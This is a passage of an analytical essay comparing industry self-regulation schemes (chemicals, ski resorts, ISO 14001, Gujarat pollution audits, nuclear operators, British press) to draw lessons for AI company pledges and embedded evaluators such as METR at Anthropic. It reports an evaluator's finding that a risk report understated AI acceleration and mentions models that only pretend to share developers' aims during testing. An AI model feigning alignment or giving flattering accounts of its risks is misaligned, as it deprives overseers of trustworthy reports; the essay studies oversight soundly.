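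They attribute the contrast to what each promise cost firms to keep and what it saved them. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability bills, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive, with the help of workers who don't want to get hurt. Cutting toxic releases usually takes capital investment, and where no law limits the chemical, the company may get no return on that investment. The code seems to have worked where it drew firms' attention to steps that were already in their interest.

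The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. They suggest that the programme helped only in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

By then the association had changed the scheme, after evidence of poor compliance. The code required members to be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group phoned 192 facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary peer review in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were able and willing to share the information.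 In 2002 the association decided to make independent certification compulsory. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

This gave researchers a clear date for a before-and-after comparison. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms and found no significant effect on accidents.

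The association added independent audits, but members' conduct did not measurably change. This may be partly because of what the auditors checked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in a draft of the emissions study that certification required a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not specify what level of emissions a plant had to reach. A firm with good records and high emissions could therefore pass. Another possible reason is that the auditors were often checking for things the law already required of everyone, since government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

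### Ski resorts and power companies

The US National Ski Areas Association founded its Sustainable Slopes programme in 2000, when many western resorts faced federal plans that would have restricted their expansion on public land. *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon, 2004) compared western resorts inside and outside the programme, using third-party environmental ratings. Resorts under closer federal oversight and stronger state environmental pressure were more likely to join, but members tended to have lower ratings than non-members. Rivera and De Leon attributed this to the programme's lack of specific environmental standards, outside oversight and sanctions for poor performance.

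Conservation groups provided the ratings, according to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, so the ratings reflect what those groups cared about. The correlation with membership also does not show that joining made any resort worse. A 2006 follow-up by Rivera and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found no evidence that members did better than non-members. That result is milder, but it still gives skiers no reason to choose a resort because it has signed.

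None of this reduced the programme's membership. High Country News counted 177 member resorts at the time of the 2004 study, and the National Ski Areas Association's *Sustainable Slopes* now lists more than 200. The programme seems to have lasted because it required little of its members, at least in its early form.

Membership figures can also hide differences between members. In the 1990s, American electric utilities joined the Climate Challenge, a programme of voluntary agreements with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) compared utilities that joined early with those that joined later. It found that late joiners were more likely than early ones to cooperate only symbolically, taking the title of participant without changing what they did.

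An average over all members combines early and late joiners, so it could show little effect even if the early joiners had made a real effort. Growth in membership is also a less reliable sign of success than usually assumed, because late joiners can free-ride on a programme's good name. But the order of joining was not random. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference between the groups to the pressures each faced, so a late joiner might not have behaved any better if it had signed sooner. Companies also joined the White House's 2023 AI pledge in three waves, so a similar comparison is possible there.

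### ISO 14001

The main favourable evidence concerns ISO 14001, a different kind of scheme. It is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. A facility must pass an outside audit to be certified, but rival firms do not have to sign anything together.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with weak swords*, compared more than 3,000 American facilities, all major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, and the difference remained after further statistical controls. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash also found that joining improved compliance with government regulations, using a sample of about 3,700 facilities. The two political scientists developed the club theory of voluntary programmes and see the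 results as support for it. The "weak sword" is the standard's mild system of monitoring and sanctions, so their finding counts against the view that a code without harsh penalties is always useless.

Other studies of the same standard have found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, including one by King, Lenox and a co-author. Nemati and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how much a facility pollutes to begin with, because a very dirty one may want the certificate mainly to reduce public pressure and inspections.

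The Responsible Care results make the favourable findings harder to interpret. The chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, yet Vidovic and colleagues found no effect. One possible reason is that facilities choose when to apply for ISO 14001, and managers may well apply when they are already planning to clean up. The chemical association imposed certification on all its members at once. If that explains the difference, some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 is selection that the statistical controls did not remove, and the chemical industry provides the fairer test of what an audit does by itself.

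### What separates the better schemes

For the Tuck School of Business, King listed what successful programmes share: campaign groups or the threat of government regulation discipline members, someone impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for discussing and changing the rules. Sustainable Slopes lacked the impartial check, as did Responsible Care before 2005. ISO 14001 has one, and the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's emissions study were also subject to a strict federal law. The certified version of Responsible Care is harder to explain, because it had an outside check and its members were already heavily regulated. It suggests that auditors need something definite to measure and that bad results must have consequences for the firm.

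*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines how the law affected whether American industrial facilities kept their commitments to police their own legal compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

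The evidence on penalties is weaker than the usual summary suggests. King and Lenox concluded that explicit sanctions, administered by informed outsiders, may be necessary. But the chemical association had never expelled a member for non-compliance and Sustainable Slopes had no sanctions, so these comparisons cannot show how much a real penalty would have added. King and Lenox rely on a contrast with American nuclear operators, whose self-regulation was backed by a government regulator. The studies also do not show whether it matters who hires the auditor. Testing that requires an experiment like the one economists ran in the Indian state of Gujarat.

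### Rare harms and few firms

Pollution is unusually easy to study because chemical plants emit it every year and the law requires members and non-members alike to report the amount. King and Lenox did not measure performance by accidents, which are too rare to reveal much about a single firm, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The same code, in the same industry and years, seems to have reduced accidents while toxic pollution stayed the same or rose, so findings about emissions are weak evidence about whether firms keep other kinds of commitments.

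The most serious AI risks are much rarer than chemical accidents, and far fewer firms could cause them. Suppose six developers each have a 1% chance of a disaster every year, and a pledge would cut that to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 55% without the pledge and 74% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the pledge had worked, even if it had halved the risk.

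A comparison group for frontier AI would also be hard to find. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study Responsible Care partly because many chemical firms stayed out of it. They note that almost all firms in other concentrated industries tend to adopt a programme at about the same time, which leaves almost no non-members to compare them with. Frontier AI is such an industry, since most of its leading developers have signed the same pledges.

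Because researchers cannot count AI disasters, they have to judge AI pledges mostly by what companies do, such as whether they test their models and publish the results. These steps are worth checking, since a company that skips them has broken its promise. But the chemical industry's auditors also checked procedures, and emissions at the certified plants fell no faster than they would have without certification.

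## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field experiment and the AI companies' evaluators

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant normally chooses a private auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports emissions over the legal limit risks losing the client to one who doesn't. Gujarat's auditors measure emissions against fixed limits, unlike the certifiers of Responsible Care, so vague standards would not explain any poor audits.

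### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, they randomly assigned 233 to a new arrangement and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Random assignment avoids the selection bias that made Responsible Care so hard to judge.

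In the new arrangement, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

Under the usual arrangement, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

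Pollution also fell at the plants in the new arrangement, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Nobody had tightened the limits or raised the penalties. The most likely explanation is that a plant could no longer count on its auditor to hide a violation from the regulator.

### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the new arrangement's parts, because the same plants got all of them together, but each part deals with a different problem. Random assignment means an auditor can't win next year's business by being lenient. Central payment stops a plant from withholding the fee until it likes the result. An auditor with no reason to please the plant may still invent readings to save the effort of visiting, and repeat measurements catch that. Paying for accuracy gives the auditor a reason to take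 care even when nobody is likely to catch a mistake.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the technicians really did come back.

Copying only one part of the package therefore may not produce the same result. For example, an industry might pay its auditors from a neutral fund but let each firm choose its auditor. The auditors would then still compete to be chosen, and the Gujarat figures don't show how much of the old dishonesty would return.

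The audits were also compulsory, and the regulator that received them had legal powers over the plants. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the firms they check report what those firms want to hear. It is weaker evidence that honest audits would change what firms do in a voluntary scheme, where a bad report may not reach anyone with the power to act on it.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

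AI companies choose their own outside evaluators. Until recently, most evaluators worked from whatever the company sent them, such as early access to a model or a draft report. An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access to internal systems much like an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step of a three-step plan. The second step is joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and the third is coordination with China. Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for its rivals or for a law. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

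On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that its first embedded team came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

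Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. That puts SecureBio in an awkward position, because the company it is reviewing will decide whether to grant them.

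Anthropic compares its evaluators' role with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator. The bank doesn't choose the examiner and can't end the arrangement, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still thought having them was better than not having them, and called the arrangement a pilot.

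The table compares METR's position with the two arrangements in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, usual arrangement | Gujarat, new arrangement | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | The plant | Chance | Anthropic |
| **Who pays?** | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| **Who repeats the checks?** | Nobody, as a rule | Independent technicians | Nobody with the same access |
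| **Who receives the results?** | The state regulator | The state regulator | Anthropic and, after removals, the public |

METR does best on payment because it takes no fee from AI companies. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so losing one company's goodwill would not bankrupt it. However, the companies give it access to models and free tokens (the units in which they sell use of a model), which it uses in its research.

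Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer financial ties. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is a very large firm and may not depend on Anthropic, but it could lose a good deal of business by annoying its partner.

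### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving

METR was already working inside Anthropic before the October announcement, studying how much AI is speeding up AI development, which matters to any promise about the pace of AI. It published the results on 5 November 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. The study therefore does not test the October terms, but it is the most thorough example so far of a frontier developer opening its records to an outsider.

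The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR described its access as unprecedented, but said that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld some information, according to the long excerpts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

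METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The METR team was not unanimous.

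METR thought AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was far from sure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The removed evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of the possible bottlenecks. METR did publish a table of the kinds of evidence it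 could and could not discuss.

### A risk report that understated the acceleration

METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier public statements. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. The August 2026 report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

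The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have pictured much less than a doubling. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules depend on how fast AI is speeding up research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that judges for itself whether it has crossed such a threshold has an interest in reporting a result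 just below it, like the readings in Gujarat. Anthropic could do this without inventing a number, by choosing the more reassuring description of a real one.

In May 2026, METR had also found problems in the same section of Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

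### How much company-granted access is worth

The November findings are good evidence that a company can let in an outsider who then publishes something unwelcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR still reported that the company was speeding up, and by more than it had said. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors who depended on a client seldom reported bad news about it.

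Access also let METR learn things it could not have learned from outside. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that adding recent internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic controlled what METR could examine. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under the new arrangement in Gujarat, a plant could not cancel a measurement partway through.

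METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It depends on the companies it evaluates for access, much as the Gujarat auditors depended on the firms they audited for fees. Even an evaluator with secure funding can't do its work if companies stop inviting it in. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

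Someone other than the company's managers could choose the evaluator. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, may request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so for the August report. Using that power would move the choice a step away from the people under review but keep it inside Anthropic.

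### Skill and secrecy

One defence of letting AI companies choose their evaluators is that hardly anyone outside the companies has the skill to judge them. Far fewer people can tell whether a test of an AI model has gone wrong, for instance because the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, than can measure the dust in a chimney. If only a handful of organisations are competent, assigning an auditor at random may produce a worse audit than letting the company choose a competent one.

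METR's experience partly supports this. It relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on the subject, and its view of the bottlenecks kept changing as it learned more. But METR also caught the miscounted survey answer and the understated acceleration, which insiders had let through. Outsiders seem able to judge the work if they get enough access and help. The shortage of skilled evaluators is a reason to train more of them, but a public body could still choose among the few available instead of the company.

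The argument for secrecy is stronger. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger that worries METR. Some information could also help people who want to misuse AI. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from evaluators because they may work for several competing companies.

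Evaluators can take precautions of their own. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive material to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames for it. There is still a real risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes no sensitive information was accessed in either.

McCandlish gave both a commercial and a safety reason for the redactions, and the public can't tell which one explains a particular gap. Heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. That study did not focus on how to build better models faster, so the companies probably had less to hide from one another.

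The October terms may not change much here. They let Anthropic redact only narrow categories of information, but the company lists computing power and training among the things it cannot share publicly, and most of the evidence missing in November was about how it trains its models.

A second evaluator could read the unredacted assessment and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, without the evidence reaching competitors. This would provide some of the checking that repeat measurements provided in Gujarat. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, which it could obtain without the invitation from Anthropic that an evaluator needs.

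## Case histories: nuclear operators, British newspapers, Bangladesh factories and banks

METR can stay inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. No American nuclear operator can dismiss its inspectors this way, because the operators run the inspectorate jointly and a company that left could lose its insurance. British newspapers, clothing brands and international banks have also tried to regulate themselves jointly, with mixed results. The table gives short answers to the five questions for each scheme. Newspapers have two columns because they replaced one scheme with another in 2014.

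| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Newspapers, 1991–2014 (PCC) | Newspapers since 2014 (IPSO) | Bangladesh factories (Bangladesh Accord) | Banks (Net-Zero Banking Alliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules?** | INPO, with its members | Editors | Mostly editors | Brands and unions | Banks |
| **Who checks?** | INPO staff and other operators' staff | The PCC, after a complaint | IPSO, usually after a complaint | The scheme's own inspectors | Each bank reports on itself |
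| **Who pays?** | Members | Members | Members | Brands | Banks |
| **What follows a breach?** | A bad grade, dearer insurance, possible suspension | A critical ruling | A correction, or a fine that IPSO has never used | Arbitration | No fine |
| **How do members leave?** | They must satisfy their insurer | They stop paying | They let the contract lapse | They let the contract lapse | They announce it |

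### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to strict ones from the government. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Until then they had kept largely to themselves, and *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 history of the industry's reform, describes each one as an "island unto itself". After Three Mile Island, every operator knew that an accident at someone else's plant could close its own.

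INPO writes its standards with its members' help and sets them above the legal minimum. On paper it is not very independent. Chief executives of the companies it inspects sit on its board and approve its dues, which provide most of its budget of about $110 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. But the dues depend on how many plants and reactors a company has, so a company can't reduce its payment in response to an inspection it disliked.

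INPO's inspections are demanding. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. They also watch the plant's operators at work in a simulator. INPO discourages checklists because it doesn't want plants to aim merely at ticking boxes. When the National Commission was writing, INPO inspected every site every two years.

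INPO then grades the plant from 1, which is excellent, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has earned a 4 must immediately explain why. According to the National Commission, about 40% of sites had a 1, only 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO announces only the top grades at the larger dinner, and a former nuclear executive compared getting one to winning an Academy Award.

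The nuclear operators' reviews of one another are close to what Elon Musk called "grading each other's homework", but the operators seem not to have gone easy on one another. If they let a dangerous plant keep running and it had an accident, they would all suffer. They also had few trade secrets to protect, since their reactors used a small number of well-known designs. Michael Bromwich, then the head of the US offshore drilling regulator, doubted that oil companies would be as willing to let competitors' staff see their technology, and AI developers have at least as much to protect as oil companies do.

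Insurance gives nuclear operators a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO and to remain members. The operators insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reads INPO's assessments and charges plants with top grades lower premiums. No operator has ever tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would probably discuss whether to cancel its cover.

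INPO can also take a complaint to a member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally suspend the member. It had never needed to suspend anyone, according to INPO's *The Role of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2007). Its authority comes more from a 1980s dispute over Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy it. INPO's concerns then led the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

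Pressure from other operators had not fixed Peach Bottom, although the case is often cited as proof of INPO's power. INPO provided the information about what was wrong, and the NRC had the legal power to stop the reactors. In other cases persuasion was enough. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during INPO's first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had dealt with particular safety problems.

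The plants have improved. In the early 1980s, the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, INPO reported, the median plant produced more than 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout.

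Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The improvements the scheme called for would therefore also save firms money, as would the accident prevention that Responsible Care seems to have achieved.

INPO has had failures too. In 2002 it reported on corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it blamed partly on a weak safety culture. Its own teams had been inspecting the plant for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because INPO keeps its grades secret. INPO argues that plant staff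 would be less frank if their words might become public. It does tell the NRC about serious problems, and if a company fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO must make sure that someone does.

The government's part in this arrangement is now changing. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, according to Camacho. Meanwhile, several new reactor companies are reluctant to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although another hoped to join and others left the possibility open. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

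### British newspapers and the Press Complaints Commission

British newspapers also paid for their own watchdog, but no insurer or government regulator backed it. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC), founded in 1991, judged complaints about newspapers against a code written by a committee of editors. The Press Board of Finance (PressBoF), a body of senior industry figures, appointed the PCC's chair and raised the PCC's money through voluntary contributions from publishers.

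In July 2011, revelations that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked people's voicemail led the government to set up a public inquiry into the press under Lord Justice Leveson. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* found that the PCC lacked any real independence from the industry. Leveson had no evidence that PressBoF, the industry body that funded the PCC, had interfered in a particular case or refused a request for money. He thought it had no need to, because the PCC's leaders knew whom they depended on. The PCC had only 16 staff, and an internal review in 2010 found it "considerably underfunded". Advertising firms fund their own watchdog in a similar way, but the PCC's chair testified that PressBoF was much more involved in spending decisions than the advertising watchdog's funders were. A watchdog's independence seems to depend on how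 much control its funders have, as well as on who they are.

The PCC's staff settled many complaints by mediation and could sometimes stop an intrusion within hours. When photographers followed the young twins of Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine had disappeared, the PCC quickly got them to stop. Newspapers lost little by complying with such requests. The PCC failed on phone hacking, which was a far more serious matter for the publisher involved. Its 2009 report appeared to clear the *News of the World* and criticised *The Guardian*, which had been investigating the hacking.

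Publishers could also leave easily. In January 2011, Northern & Shell, which published the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*, stopped paying its contribution. The PCC could no longer handle complaints about those papers, which mainly hurt readers and the people the papers wrote about. Northern & Shell's owner, Richard Desmond, said he had lost confidence in the PCC's independence. Leveson suspected this explanation was partly self-serving but thought it easy to understand.

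### The proposal to bind publishers by contract

Lord Black, the chairman of PressBoF, presented Leveson with the newspaper publishers' plan for a replacement regulator. Each publisher would sign a five-year contract with the regulator, agreeing to pay its share, follow the code and cooperate with investigations for the full term, even if it wanted to leave sooner. The regulator would be able to impose fines.

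The Leveson Inquiry's *Analysis of the Model Proposed by the PCC and PressBoF* accepted that the proposed contracts would provide a reasonable degree of certainty for five years. After that, the system would depend on publishers choosing to sign again, and a majority might agree to a much weaker one. Leveson saw no remedy, since nobody can be made to sign a contract for ever. He also found that a newspaper could leave the system sooner if it was sold, because the seller would only have to use "all reasonable endeavours" to see that the buyer joined.

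Leveson doubted that anyone would enforce the contract. Readers would have no rights under it, so the plan relied partly on newspaper companies suing one another, and he could not see why they would want to. Suing a rival is expensive, and a publisher that did so might be sued next. Contract disputes also tend to end in compensation, which does not necessarily make the losing side keep its promise.

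The industry would still have had a large say over the regulator. Serving editors would hold 12 of the 17 seats on the committee that wrote the code, although the regulator would have to approve any changes. Two industry members and two members of the public would have to agree unanimously on the regulator's chair, so the industry could veto any candidate. Five of the 13 members of the complaints committee would be working editors. Lord Black said that working editors understood newsrooms and that newspapers would be more willing to follow a code editors had written. Leveson thought editors could advise the committees without having a vote. He noted that Britain has so few national newspaper editors that those judging a case would inevitably know the person accused.

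Leveson's inquiry also asked editors what they would have to do differently under the proposed system. Some expected administrative changes, but none said their paper's ethical conduct would have to change. Their standards may already have been high, or the proposal may have required very little of them. Leveson concluded that it required very little, because the abuses he was investigating had happened in newsrooms with much the same rules.

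Publishers who did not already want to join would have had few reasons to do so. One proposal was to limit press cards to journalists whose employers had signed up to an ethical code, but in July 2012 the association that issues the cards failed to reach the 75% majority it needed to change its rules. Leveson also disliked the idea because it resembled licensing journalists and could punish them for their employers' decisions.

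### IPSO's record

Leveson recommended in 2012 that an independent body check whether a press regulator met certain standards. The government created one, the Press Recognition Panel, under a royal charter. Parliament also passed a law that could have made publishers outside an approved regulator pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won. Ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Street, Harker and Cross note in *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation* that Leveson's proposals were not carried out in full despite popular and parliamentary support.

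Most publishers instead created the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014 and bound them with five-year contracts. Its members fund it through a separate company, as IPSO's *What we do* explains. Most national newspapers and almost all local ones belong to it, but *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* never joined. The Panel has approved only one regulator, the smaller Impress.

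Leveson's worry about the end of the five years has not come true so far. When the first contracts ended in 2019, only two of 83 publishers, both small specialist publications, declined to sign again, according to the News Media Association's *IPSO Announces All Major Publishers Stay On Board For Second Term*. IPSO's new contract, the *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025), is still only between IPSO and the publisher.

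His doubts about enforcement have held up better. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million after what it calls a standards investigation. Tobitt (2023), in *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation*, reported that an external review that year found IPSO had never held one and that the chance of its doing so looked "remote". For example, IPSO had declined to investigate *The Jewish Chronicle* and instead monitored the paper and trained its staff. According to Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, IPSO had still not investigated or fined any member by June 2026. They are hostile critics who call IPSO a sham, but the external review supports their factual account up to 2023.

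IPSO's threshold for an investigation partly explains this. Sparkes and Chivers say breaches should have to be serious or systemic, but IPSO requires both. A newspaper could therefore commit one serious breach, or a long series of minor ones, without reaching the threshold. The rules don't fully explain it, though, because IPSO didn't use the extra formal powers it gained when publishers voted on rule changes. According to Press Gazette, these changes let IPSO open inquiries without waiting for a complaint and removed several ways for publishers to resist an investigation.

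An unused penalty is not always a sign of weakness. INPO had never suspended a member either, perhaps because operators corrected their faults first. But INPO regularly gives plants poor grades, which cost them money. IPSO upholds some complaints, but the consequences are mild. HoldtheFrontPage's *Publishers should be fined for Editors' Code breaches, says report* describes a Scottish daily that identified several victims of sexual assault. This was one of the cases that led the Press Recognition Panel in 2024 to call IPSO a "complaints handler rather than a regulator". IPSO replied that the Panel had exceeded its role, which was to approve regulators.

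Wragg (2019) argues in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction* that IPSO can discipline publishers only with their consent, because they can eventually walk away from its contract. If a regulator fined a large newspaper group £1 million, the group might not sign again. This would explain how IPSO has kept nearly all its members and never fined any of them. Clothing brands, however, signed a contract that did not work this way.

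### Clothing brands and unions in Bangladesh

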